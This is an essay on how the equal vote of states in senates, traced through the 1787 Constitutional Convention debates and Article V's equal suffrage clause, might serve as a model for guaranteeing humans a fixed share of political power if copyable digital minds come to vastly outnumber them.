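# Equal representation of unequal units in senates as a model for a fixed human share of political power

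## A human minority and the idea of an equal chamber

A federation joins several smaller political communities under a common government. Most federations elect at least one legislative house roughly in proportion to population, and some also give their member states a say that does not depend on population. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 residents and California nearly 40 million, but each elects two US senators under a compromise that large and small states reached in 1787. Australia's six states also elect equal numbers of senators. In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states.

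A *unit* here is a state, canton or member country that counts as one body in a vote. *Equal-unit representation* gives every unit the same number of seats or votes, regardless of population. It usually applies in an *upper chamber*, the second house of a legislature, which must approve some or all laws.

A small invented case shows the mechanism. Three units form a federation: Alder has eight million people, Birch and Cedar have one million each. The lower house has ten seats, one for every million people. The upper chamber has three, one for each unit. A law needs a majority in both, and members from the same unit always vote alike. Alder on its own wins the lower house by eight to two and loses the upper chamber by two to one, so its bill fails. Birch and Cedar together carry the upper chamber and lose the lower house. Only when Alder wins over one of the small units does anything pass.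 The two million people in the small units can therefore refuse a law, but they cannot make one over the objection of the other eight million. (In practice the line is blurrier, since a chamber that can block everything can bargain for a good deal.)

If computers come to run minds with interests of their own, humans could be outnumbered and might, like small states, want a power of this kind.

### Why copying upsets one person, one vote

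A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer and may have interests of its own. It could be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Whether any digital minds exist yet is an open question. The political difficulty arises if they come to exist, have a fair claim to count as persons, and are easy to copy.

Equal voting among humans depends on facts about reproduction that constitutions leave unstated. A new voter takes nine months to gestate and about eighteen years to reach voting age, is expensive to raise, and often votes differently from the parents. A party that wants to win the next election has to persuade voters because it cannot manufacture them. These limits don't apply to software. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that programs are easy to copy exactly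 wherever there is hardware to run them, and that hardware production can expand as long as its output covers the cost. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Each copy is also an adult from the start and has the original's opinions.

If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 months and more than a trillion after 40. The monthly rate is hypothetical, and a shortage of chips or electricity would stop the growth at some point. But a slower rate would mostly delay these totals. At one doubling a year, passing 8 billion would take 33 years, about a human generation.

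Digital voters could come to outnumber humans without anyone planning it, but a faction could also copy them deliberately to win an election. If it were losing by 20,000 votes, it could rent computers and start 20,001 copies of a loyal supporter. It is also unclear how many people these copies would be. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be a new person or only another instance of the original person. If it is only another instance, it is hard to see why it should get its own vote, at least until its experiences have made it a different person.

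The law professor Ryan Calo turned the problem into a thought experiment, first in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) and later in *What Ex Machina's Alex Garland Gets Wrong About Artificial Intelligence*, where he called it the "Copy or Vote Paradox". An AI announces that it has become self-aware, and no one can discredit the claim. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court treated procreation as a basic civil right. Copying is the only way it knows to reproduce, so it claims a right to copy itself. The copies ask to be counted for representation in Congress, and eventually they ask for the vote. Granting all of this to beings that can copy themselves without limit would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks whether the machine should lose the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy.

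Seats in the US House of Representatives follow the total population of each state, including children and noncitizens, so copies of an AI that counted as residents would shift power toward the states with the most data centers before any of them voted. Calo concludes more generally that law and institutions presuppose beings with roughly human characteristics, and that AI cannot have the full set of human rights unless those institutions change radically.

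The paradox probably doesn't require a strict choice between two rights. A state could limit how fast minds copy themselves, or give each copy less than a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Calo on this point, explore both options.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds form an enormous supermajority of the population, ordinary democratic principles entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property itself. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income while digital minds keep multiplying. The payment falls toward what a digital mind needs to subsist, which may be far less than a human needs to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom see no way to avoid this without favoring humans over minds of equal moral status, restricting how digital minds reproduce, or combining the two.

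Either remedy looks like discrimination, and they ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They test this by imagining the same rule applied to humans who could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would very likely limit births. If people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would make people share a single vote with their duplicates, so that someone with 99 duplicates would hold one hundredth of a vote, as would each duplicate. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

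This vote-sharing rule resembles a senate in that it gives a whole line of copies a fixed weight, however many members the line has, much as a senate does for each state. It works less well for minds that did not begin as copies of a voter. A company that trains a million distinct minds has no vote of its own to divide among them, so they get either new votes or none.

In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state the choice more generally. They hold that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer their propositions as very tentative, but this one seems hard to escape because it depends on the minds being mass-produced and reliable in their support, and hardly at all on any theory of consciousness. They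 add that a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies had the same moral status as everyone else, to remove the reward for making them.

### Expert forecasts

Estimates of when a digital population might appear and how large it might grow are largely guesswork. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. Respondents gave numerical estimates and could add written reasons. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, but its questions covered only those whose capacity for welfare (for being benefited or harmed in a way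 that matters morally) was at least roughly that of a typical human.

The median respondent thought digital minds 90 percent likely to be possible in principle, and gave a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. The questions about growth and rights asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans within ten. The mean forecasts, excluding respondents who answered "never", were much longer, at about 89 years for a billion and 498 years for a trillion, because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries.

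The survey's figures measure welfare in human equivalents, whereas elections count individuals. Every mind in the survey had at least about a human's capacity for welfare, so a trillion humans' worth of welfare implies at most about a trillion minds, and fewer if some have much greater capacity than a person. The figures therefore give a rough upper limit on the number of such minds but no lower limit.

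Respondents thought digital minds would probably demand civil rights that most citizens would not favor. Their median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would favor basic protection from harm for digital minds but only 30 percent would favor civil rights such as self-ownership. They also gave a median 70 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would by then be consistently demanding civil rights, and in that question Caviola and Saad listed the right to vote as an example. Some respondents remarked that 10,000 is a low threshold in a population of billions. Respondents did not separately forecast support for digital suffrage.

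Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important, and one respondent called the growth estimates the most speculative answers given so far. The survey is decent evidence that people who have thought about the subject take the possibility of a very large digital population seriously, but weak evidence about whether or when one will arrive.

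### The law in late 2026

No country gives AI systems a vote, and several American states have passed laws against the legal personhood that might one day lead to one. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons but cannot vote, so a ban on AI personhood affects much more than elections. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, lists bans enacted in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and notes a pending court challenge to the Utah law. Tennessee followed on April 28, 2026. Its law, introduced as a bill in 2025 and now Public Chapter 781, excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, 2025).

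Similar bills have stalled elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the last action listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) is its placement on the Senate's agenda in April. By June, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the state had adopted almost no AI rules and the sponsor was considering new versions. Ohio's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes further than most because it would also declare AI systems nonsentient, in addition to barring them from personhood. It seems unlikely to pass soon, since Trau reported on November 9 in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that the legislature would probably finish its session without regulating AI.

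The sponsors have mostly had more immediate concerns than AI voters. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their software. Elections did come up in Tennessee, where the House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

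Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. As protection for human political power, however, they are too easy to repeal, because they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can overturn by an ordinary majority. That majority is a human one while only humans vote. But once a legislature had admitted digital minds to the electorate, the enlarged electorate could rewrite the rules, and humans might be a very small part of it.

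### Eight billion and eight hundred billion

Suppose a world has 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, and each digital mind has as good a claim to a vote as any human. These numbers are an assumption, chosen because a hundred-to-one ratio is easy to work with. They are not a forecast and do not come from the survey.

Under one person, one vote, humans cast 8 of every 808 votes, slightly less than 1 percent. In a 500-seat house divided in proportion to population, they would hold about five seats. If the digital population then grew tenfold, the human share would fall to about a tenth of 1 percent, even if the number of humans stayed the same.

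A *fixed human share* is a portion of political power that belongs to biological humans and does not shrink as other populations grow. One way to create it would be a *human chamber*, a hypothetical legislative house that only biological humans elect and that would have to approve every law. The human 1 percent could then block any bill, as Birch and Cedar can, but would still need digital votes in the other house to pass one. They would keep this veto even if the digital population grew tenfold again.

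Calo poses the dilemma but does not design a legislature to resolve it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss shared votes and limits on creating digital minds as remedies for voting, but they leave open which institutions could protect humans indefinitely once machines outnumber and outpace them. None of these discussions works out a human chamber in detail, including who elects it, which bills it can stop and who may abolish it. Federations have had to settle all three matters for their senates, where small states keep an equal vote among large ones, but it is unclear whether humans could keep an equal vote among digital minds.

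## How the equal vote of the states was agreed in 1787

The equal vote of the American states is older than the Senate. When delegates from the colonies first met as a Congress in 1774, they gave each colony one vote, explaining that they could not determine each colony's importance. Benjamin Franklin quoted their resolution in 1787, in a paper that appears in Madison's *Monday, June 11*. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, kept the rule, giving each state's delegation one vote in a single-house Congress.

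The Constitutional Convention met in Philadelphia in May 1787 to repair the Articles. James Madison, a Virginia delegate who opposed equal votes for the states, took notes every day and left the fullest account. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* prints his notes beside the shorter ones of Robert Yates of New York, who supported equal votes. The two sets agree on the main arguments, though they are not fully independent, since Madison later copied some passages from Yates into his own notes. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, who had sat in Congress when it drew up the Articles, told the Convention that he had voted for equal votes then against his judgment, because the country was in danger and the small states would not give way.

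The Convention itself voted by states, one vote each. Before it opened, Gouverneur Morris and other Pennsylvanians had wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote, arguing that the small states would use it to block every good plan. The Virginians stopped them. According to a note by Madison that Max Farrand printed in 1911, the Virginians thought the small states would give up equality more readily during debate than if someone demanded it at the start. But the small states kept their equal vote in the Convention and later used it to win an equal vote in the Senate.

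Virginia's plan, which Edmund Randolph presented at the end of May, replaced the single-house Congress with a national legislature of two houses, where votes would be proportional to either the money each state contributed or the number of its free inhabitants. According to the Quill Project's records for May 30, George Read of Delaware warned that his state's instructions forbade its delegates to accept any change to equal votes, and that they might have to leave. On June 9 David Brearley of New Jersey calculated that proportional voting would give Virginia 16 of 90 votes and Georgia one. He did not claim that an equal vote for Georgia was fair either. According to the Quill Project's text of his speech, the only remedy he could see was to spread out a map, erase the borders and cut the country into thirteen equal parts. His colleague William Paterson said New Jersey would never join on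 Virginia's terms, while James Wilson said Pennsylvania would join only on those terms.

Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed the eventual solution on June 11. Under his plan, states would have votes in proportion to population in the first house and one vote each in the second. That day the delegates accepted proportional votes for the first house but rejected equal votes for the second by six states to five.

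Paterson answered with the New Jersey Plan, which kept the structure of the Articles but gave Congress more power, as Teaching American History's *The Revised Virginia Plan and the New Jersey Plan* explains. Center for the Study of Federalism's *New Jersey Plan* lists as supporters most of New Jersey's delegates along with those of Connecticut, Delaware and New York, and notes that these were not simply the small states. CSAC's *The New Jersey Plan, 15 June 1787* (2024) adds that some of the plan's backers opposed a national government in principle. The Convention voted the plan down on June 19. Ten days later it confirmed proportional votes in the first house, and Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut moved for equal votes in the second. He said the union was "partly national; partly federal", so each house could follow one of the two principles.

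### The arguments of June 30

Wilson replied the next morning that, on the estimates the delegates were using, the seven smallest states had 24 of the 90 shares and could overrule states with the other 66. In the Quill Project record of the day, he asked whether the delegates were forming a government for men or for "imaginary beings called States". He argued that only people had rights that a government existed to protect, and he would not see more than three quarters of them give up theirs for an artificial system. He accepted that the small states could not pass a law without the first house's consent. That removed only half of his objection, because a government can also fail by doing too little, and the delegates had come to cure that fault.

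Alexander Hamilton of New York had made a related point the day before. Delaware had about 40,000 people and Pennsylvania about 400,000. Hamilton argued that Delaware would lose power if it had a tenth of Pennsylvania's votes, but that its citizens would be no less free if each of their votes counted for as much as a Pennsylvanian's.

Ellsworth denied that the minority would rule. He said the few would have a check in one house to save them from being "destroyed by the many", much as the House of Lords could defend its members' rights against the Commons. The dangers he described were fairly modest. If a treaty allowed only three or four free ports, the large states might combine to put them at Boston, at Philadelphia and on the Chesapeake, and might divide the high offices among themselves in the same way. Wilson thought the large states were more likely to be rivals than allies. Madison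 had argued on June 28, in a speech included in the University of Groningen's *Debate on State Equality in the Senate (June 28-July 2)*, that Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia had no common interest because they depended on fish, flour and tobacco respectively.

Ellsworth also said that no good measure had ever failed in Congress for want of a majority of states. Madison had at least a partial answer, recorded in *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787*. He remembered a single delegate who held out against six states for three days, and the measure passed only after they gave him what he wanted in return for his vote.

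Gunning Bedford of Delaware considered the question settled, because the states already had a pact that gave each of them an equal vote. The small states, he said, would accept no other terms. He dismissed appeals to fairness because the states that favored proportional votes all stood to gain from them. Even Georgia, though small, voted with the large states because it expected to grow. "I do not, gentlemen, trust you," he said, in Yates's version. He warned that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally with more honor. Rufus King of Massachusetts rebuked him, and on July 5 Bedford explained himself in narrower terms, which the Quill Project records also give. He said the small states would treat the pact as binding until the large ones broke it. Foreign creditors would then have good reason to deal with the states still willing to meet their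 obligations.

Madison replied that a party demanding performance of a contract should have performed it itself, and that Connecticut's legislature had recently refused to pay what Congress asked. Paterson's private notes contain a good answer. If every violation canceled the pact, any state could escape it by breaking it, whereas undoing an agreement ought to take the same consent as making it. This seems right to me as a point about contracts, but it implied more than either side wanted.

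The Articles also required every state's consent to any amendment, but delegates from small states took part when the Convention decided that nine states could bring the new Constitution into force.

King suggested a different kind of protection for the small states, a constitution that listed the rights of states just as state constitutions listed the rights of individuals. Scotland had joined England in 1707 with far fewer seats in Parliament and a set of written guarantees, which in King's view the English had kept. He expected people to call this mere paper security, and answered that if a written agreement cannot hold back superior force, having no agreement will not either. Paterson noted in reply that the Scottish union was a full merger, which bribery had helped to bring about, and that it had a king.

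Madison's objection went deeper than the others because he accepted Ellsworth's premise that any interest in danger of attack ought to have a constitutional power of defense. But he argued that the states were divided mainly by whether they had slaves, and so between North and South, rather than by size. An equal vote for every state would therefore protect the wrong minority. It would defend the small states, which had little in common, and ignore the division over which the majority was likely to use its power.

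The votes on the Senate do not follow the line Madison drew. Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia sided with Pennsylvania, while Maryland sided with New Jersey. But those votes were about who would hold power, and Madison was predicting what people would fight over once they held it. Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited* supports him to some extent. Its introduction describes the quarrel over size receding in July as the one over slavery grew. His principle, however, gives a defense to any threatened interest, whether or not it deserves one, and the interest he had in mind was that of slaveholders. It would have given nothing to the enslaved, who had the most to fear from a majority of voters.

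### From the tie to the final vote

On Monday, July 2, the vote on Ellsworth's motion was tied, partly by chance. Georgia had opposed equal votes in June, but now its two delegates split. Maryland voted yes because one of its delegates was absent, which left Luther Martin, a firm supporter of equality, to cast the state's vote alone. Sherman said the Convention was at a full stop. The delegates then chose a committee with one member from each state. Wilson had objected, in Madison's *Monday, July 2*, that such a committee would decide by the very rule in dispute. The committee included Paterson, Bedford and Martin, but not Wilson or Madison.

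The table shows how the states voted on equal votes in the second house.

| Date | For | Against | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland | Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | None |
| July 2 | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland | Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina | Georgia |
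| July 7 | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina | Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina | Massachusetts, Georgia |
| July 16 | Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina | Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina, Georgia | Massachusetts |

The committee reported on July 5, proposing one member of the first house for every 40,000 inhabitants and an equal vote for each state in the second. Bills to raise or spend money would have to start in the first house, and the second could not amend them. Each part of the proposal was conditional on the other. Madison noted that the members from states opposed to equality had barely accepted it, while the other side plainly thought it had won.

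The small states' real sacrifice was their equal vote in the first house. Under the Articles they had an equal vote on everything Congress did, and now they would have it in only one of two chambers. In Madison's *Saturday, July 7*, Paterson called this a full concession and said he would vote against the report because it yielded too much.

The clause on money bills was meant as a further concession to the large states, but the delegates disagreed about whether it was worth anything. Madison thought it worthless because senators who wanted a money bill could find a member of the other house to introduce it, pass him their amendments privately, and reject bills until one arrived in the form they liked. Gerry called the clause the cornerstone of the whole settlement. The outcome supported Madison's view more than Gerry's, since the finished Constitution kept only a weaker version, under which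 bills to raise revenue must begin in the House of Representatives but the Senate may amend them.

How to count slaves was a separate bargain, mostly between North and South. The delegates took their formula from a 1783 resolution of Congress on sharing out taxes, which counted three fifths of the enslaved population. Paterson objected on July 9 that a representative assembly stands in for a meeting of the people, and that slaves would have no vote at such a meeting. Madison agreed, and *Monday, July 9* records his reply that the same doctrine ruled out equal votes for small states. On July 11 the three-fifths rule lost by six states to four. The next day William Davie of North Carolina said his state would never join if slaves were counted at less than three fifths. The delegates then tied the rule to direct taxes as well and accepted it by six states to two, with two divided. Southern states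 gained seats for people to whom they gave no vote, but would also owe a larger share of any direct tax.

Two days before the final vote, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a senate of 36 members, ranging from one each for Delaware and Rhode Island to five for Virginia. Madison and Wilson supported it. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey answered that the small states would never give up their equality, and the motion lost by six states to four. Gerry liked the idea but saw no hope of it passing. His colleague Caleb Strong, in Madison's *Saturday, July 14*, gave what was probably the most important reason to compromise, that Congress was nearly at an end and the union would soon dissolve without some accommodation.

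On July 16 the whole package passed by five states to four. Gerry and Strong voted yes and their colleagues King and Nathaniel Gorham voted no, so Massachusetts's vote did not count. New York's delegates had left, New Hampshire's had not yet arrived, and Rhode Island never sent any. The resolution, which Madison's *Monday, July 16* gives in full, assigned 21 of the 65 House seats to the five winning states and 26 to the four losing ones. If each state's vote had been weighted by its seats, with Massachusetts's eight split evenly, the package would have lost by 30 to 25. With New York's six it would have passed by 31 to 30, assuming New York had voted as before. Wilson's complaint that one third of the people was defeating two thirds therefore overstates the imbalance on July 16 and fits the tie of July 2 much better.

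### Three designs the delegates passed over

Madison's alternative followed from his claim about slavery. One house would represent states by their free inhabitants only, and the other by all inhabitants, counting slaves as if they were free. Suppose the North had 300,000 free people, and the South 200,000 free people and 150,000 slaves. The North would hold 60 percent of the first house and the South about 54 percent of the second, so neither could pass a law without some support from the other. In reality, the South may not have had a majority in the second house. The apportionment of July 16, which counted three-fifths of the slaves, gave the eight northern states 36 seats and the five southern states 29. Counting all the slaves would have narrowed that gap but might not have closed it.

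Madison hesitated to propose the scheme formally. He did not want to encourage a conflict that was likely to arise anyway, and he saw that the two houses would have unequal powers, which would upset the balance between the regions. He raised it again on July 9, adding the argument that the second house was meant to guard property. The delegates never voted on it.

Franklin proposed that the states' voting power in the second house depend on the subject. He thought the small states feared for their liberty and the large ones for their money, and that both should give something up, as a carpenter trims both planks when they don't fit. Every state would send the same number of delegates. The states would vote equally on the appointment of officials and on anything that affected a state's sovereignty or its authority over its own citizens. On taxes and spending, each state's votes would be proportional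 to what it paid into the treasury, just as the joint owners of a ship voted on her voyages according to their shares.

It is hard to sort questions between two voting rules. A law that taxes whiskey to pay for soldiers both raises money and extends federal authority inside each state, so someone would have to decide which rule applied. Franklin's draft already needed an awkward correction for import duties, because merchants in port states paid them while customers elsewhere bore part of the cost. Madison objected more generally to any such division. He was willing to let states vote equally whenever the government acted on states rather than individuals, but he challenged the other delegates to name a case in which it would not act on individuals. Randolph came to the Convention on July 16 with a similar plan to list the subjects on which small states needed an equal vote, but he dropped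 it when he found that they had just won an equal vote on every subject.

Sherman offered the third design inside the committee, where he was standing in for Ellsworth, who was ill. Each state would have an equal vote in the second house, but no decision would pass there unless the states in favor also contained a majority of the country's inhabitants. Today this would be called a *double majority*, a rule that requires a majority of both people and units. Someone had proposed a similar condition in 1777, during the debates on the Articles. The committee discussed Sherman's proposal only briefly and did not approve it.

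Sherman's condition would have added little for laws, which already needed a majority in the proportional house. It would have mattered most for decisions that the second house could take alone. If the second house alone approved treaties in the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the two small units could approve one against the wishes of Alder's much larger population. Under Sherman's condition they would also need Alder's agreement. The condition would have met one of Madison's main complaints, that a minority could impose measures on the majority through powers that only the Senate held, but not his complaint that the small states could block bills or demand favors for letting them through.

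### Principle and the power to refuse

Madison later had to defend the clause he had opposed for seven weeks. In February 1788, while urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, he discussed the Senate in *The Federalist 62*. Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally attribute it to Madison. Madison reasoned that if one nation should have proportional votes and a league of independent states should have equal ones, a union that is partly each may reasonably mix the two. He then set this reasoning aside as superfluous, because everyone agreed that the equal vote was the result "not of theory" but of mutual concession. The small states were unlikely to accept a government more to the liking of the large ones, so the large states had to choose the lesser evil.

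Madison was arguing for ratification and had good reason to use any principled case for the equal vote, so the fact that he relied on one so little is some evidence that the vote was a concession. He had lost the argument in Philadelphia, which may have inclined him to blame his opponents' stubbornness, but the debates mostly support his account. John Rutledge of South Carolina, who was also on the losing side, said on July 16 that the small states were fixed in their position and that the large ones had only to decide whether to yield. Gerry and Strong, whose votes kept Massachusetts from defeating the package, both defended it as better than no agreement.

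It is less clear whether the small states would have walked out. Gorham asked what would become of Delaware alone beside Pennsylvania, and Madison doubted that New Jersey would choose to stand by itself. The large states could have tested the threat by proposing a constitution of their own. On the morning of July 17 several of their delegates met to discuss what to do, with some small-state delegates looking on. A few were ready to hold firm, others preferred to give in, and they parted without a plan. Madison thought the meeting probably convinced the small states that they had nothing to fear. The threat worked even though it was uncertain, because enough large-state delegates were unwilling to risk the union by testing it.

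Bargaining strength alone does not explain why the small states, having refused so much, accepted proportional votes in one house and equal votes in the other. Principle also had some influence. Sherman had proposed this arrangement before the deadlock, and he defended equal votes mainly as a way to preserve the state governments, whatever their size. The idea of a government partly national and partly federal also made it a natural compromise for both sides.

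*The Federalist 62*, written after the equal vote was agreed, finds some advantages in it. The equal vote recognizes the sovereignty that the states retain and helps them to keep it, which large states should want as much as small ones. It also adds an obstacle to bad laws, of which Madison thought the country made too many. He admits that it may sometimes stop good laws too, and trusts the large states to use their power over money against unreasonable vetoes. His view on protecting the small states had hardly changed since June 30. He writes that this protection would be "more rational" if the small states had common interests, distinct from those of the other states, that would otherwise be in particular danger.

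## Article V and guarantees that resist amendment

The compromise of July 1787 gave each state an equal vote in the Senate, but a later amendment could still take it away. In September, in the Convention's last days, the delegates guarded against this with a form of *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law.

A constitution can entrench a rule to different degrees. It may require a supermajority to change the rule, such as two thirds of the legislature. It may require the consent of whoever the rule protects, however large the majority in favor of changing it. Or it may forbid the change altogether. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, the philosopher Peter Suber calls an outright ban complete entrenchment and anything weaker incomplete, though he suspects that a difficult enough procedure amounts to a ban. He also points out that the same threshold can be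 easy to meet for one rule and hard for another. If repeal required 80 percent of a national vote, a rule permitting slavery would soon be repealed, while one protecting freedom of religion might last forever.

A supermajority requirement protects a minority only while the minority's opponents fall short of the required number. The constitution that the British Parliament enacted for South Africa in 1909 forbade taking the vote from people in the Cape because of their race, unless two thirds of both houses agreed in a joint sitting. In 1952 the courts blocked a government's attempt to do this with simple majorities. The government then packed parliament to reach two thirds, as Suber recounts. It enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled the new seats mostly with its own supporters. The extra senators would not have helped the government if the constitution had required the consent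 of the voters at risk.

### The two provisos of September 1787

Article V of the American Constitution lets two thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment, which takes effect once three quarters of the states ratify it. Two thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but they never have. The article ends with two exceptions, and the slave states got theirs first. In Madison's *Monday, September 10*, John Rutledge of South Carolina says he could never let states with no interest in slaves, and a prejudice against owning them, alter the articles on slavery. The delegates agreed that no amendment made before 1808 could change the clauses that protected the slave trade and limited direct taxes.

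Five days later Roger Sherman asked for something similar for every state. He feared that three quarters of the states might abolish a particular state or take away its equality in the Senate. His motion would have required a state's consent to any amendment affecting its Senate vote or its "internal police" (its power to regulate its own affairs). Madison's *Saturday, September 15* records his objection that every state would then want special provisos for its boundaries, its exports and so on. The motion lost by eight states to three. Sherman next moved to delete Article V, and only Connecticut and New Jersey voted with him. Gouverneur Morris, who in May had wanted to refuse the small states an equal vote, then proposed the Senate half of Sherman's first motion. The delegates accepted it without debate because of what Madison called the "circulating murmurs of the small States". It provides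 that no state can be "deprived of its equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its consent.

A state can agree to give up its equal representation in the Senate, although people often call this clause unamendable. *Mader on Constitutional Unamendability* (Legal History Blog, 2016) presents George Mader's argument that the original Constitution had only two unamendable provisions, one that expired in 1808 and the ban on religious tests for office. How a state would give its consent is unsettled. In the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, Robert Natelson asks whether the state's legislature could consent alone, whether the state would need a convention or a change to its own constitution, and whether it could later withdraw its consent.

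Small states as a group are well protected even without the clause, because any thirteen states can block an amendment. At the 2020 census, 33 of the 50 states had fewer people than the average, so an amendment to apportion Senate votes strictly by population would need the support of at least 21 states that would lose by it. The clause matters more to a single state that the others have turned against, which was the case Sherman described.

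### Repealing the guarantee first

Article V's equal suffrage clause protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but does not expressly protect itself from repeal. Suppose one amendment deleted the clause and a second then reapportioned the Senate. The first would not take away any state's equal vote, and by the time of the second, the Constitution would no longer require a state's consent to losing it. *Saving Democracy from the Senate*, by Froomkin and Froomkin, lists repealing the clause as a possible route to reform. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Article V* raises the same possibility but leaves open whether the general power to amend takes priority over the exception or the two have equal rank.

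Some scholars who think the clause can be repealed rely on popular sovereignty. Edward Corwin and Mary Ramsey argued in 1951 that the power to amend the Constitution is the same power that made it, so it can lift any limit it once set, and the clause has only the "moral force of a promise". Vile quotes and rejects their argument in *Limitations on the Constitutional Amending Process*.

Senators argued in 1861 about whether a constitutional guarantee could resist amendment. Congress was trying to hold the slave states in the Union by proposing the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery inside a state. Stephen Douglas said it would be as sacred as the guarantee of two senators per state. James Mason of Virginia agreed, but said three quarters of the states could alter either one. Mason wanted real protection for slavery, which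 gave him a motive to belittle this offer but not to exaggerate the weakness of such guarantees in general. War broke out before enough states could ratify the amendment.

On the other side, GPO's *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022) holds that repealing the clause first and then doing what it forbade would still violate its plain language. But the first step would already have removed that language. Linder makes a better argument, about the Corwin Amendment, in *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?* If the drafters meant to rule out a result, he argues, it cannot matter whether their successors reach it by one amendment or two, and only a "hidebound formalist" would think otherwise. Vile adds that the country has accepted both the three-quarters rule and the consent rule, and that it is unclear why only the first should bind it. He thinks the nation is free to write a new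 constitution, but not to keep this one and ignore one of its rules.

Suber reports in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that most commentators read Article V's equal suffrage clause as implicitly protecting itself, because otherwise it would be nearly pointless. They seem to be right. Sherman wanted the clause because he feared three quarters of the states acting together. Read literally, it would not stop them, since they could pass one amendment repealing the clause and another ending equal suffrage about as easily as they could pass a single amendment.

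The courts have not settled the matter. In *Dodge v. Woolsey* (1855) the Supreme Court called the clause a "permanent and unalterable" exception to the amending power, but only in passing. Linder notes that the Court has never struck down an amendment for exceeding that power.

Drafters who foresee that a protective rule could itself be repealed can make the rule apply to its own repeal. The constitution of New South Wales, an Australian state, required a referendum to abolish its upper house and another to repeal that requirement. When the state's parliament tried to do both without referendums, the courts stopped it, in a case that ended in 1932.

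Suber himself thinks that an amendment that the text forbids still becomes law if officials and the public come to accept it, and that a later generation may in turn refuse to be bound by it. The delegates of 1787 had little standing to disagree, since they were replacing the Articles of Confederation without the unanimous consent that the Articles required. Elbridge Gerry warned them on September 10 that if nine of the thirteen states could dissolve the old compact, six of the nine could dissolve the new one.

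### Keeping the seats and changing their worth

A reformer can also leave the clause alone and make the seats it protects less valuable. Natelson observes that an amendment could give every state one senator, or three, or ten. He leaves open whether an amendment could move the Senate's powers to another body or abolish the Senate. Froomkin and Froomkin think both would be lawful, and also suggest adding senators elected by the whole nation. With a hundred of these, each state would still have its two seats, but in a chamber twice the size.

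Lester Orfield, a legal scholar whom Linder cites, argued in 1930 that abolishing the Senate would leave the states equal, since each would have no senators. Linder rejects this argument because a state with no vote has no suffrage. He would still uphold abolition, because he thinks the framers cared more about a constitution that could adapt than about this one clause. He would judge lesser changes by their motive. He thinks an amendment removing the Senate's power over treaties would be valid unless its supporters were reacting specifically to how senators from small states had used that power. Linder concedes that a court would struggle to find one motive among all the members of Congress and state legislators who voted for an amendment. His test is also an odd form of protection, since a small state loses just as much whatever the motive. But Article V gives small states little basis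 for objecting, since it guarantees an equal vote in the Senate without specifying which powers the Senate must keep.

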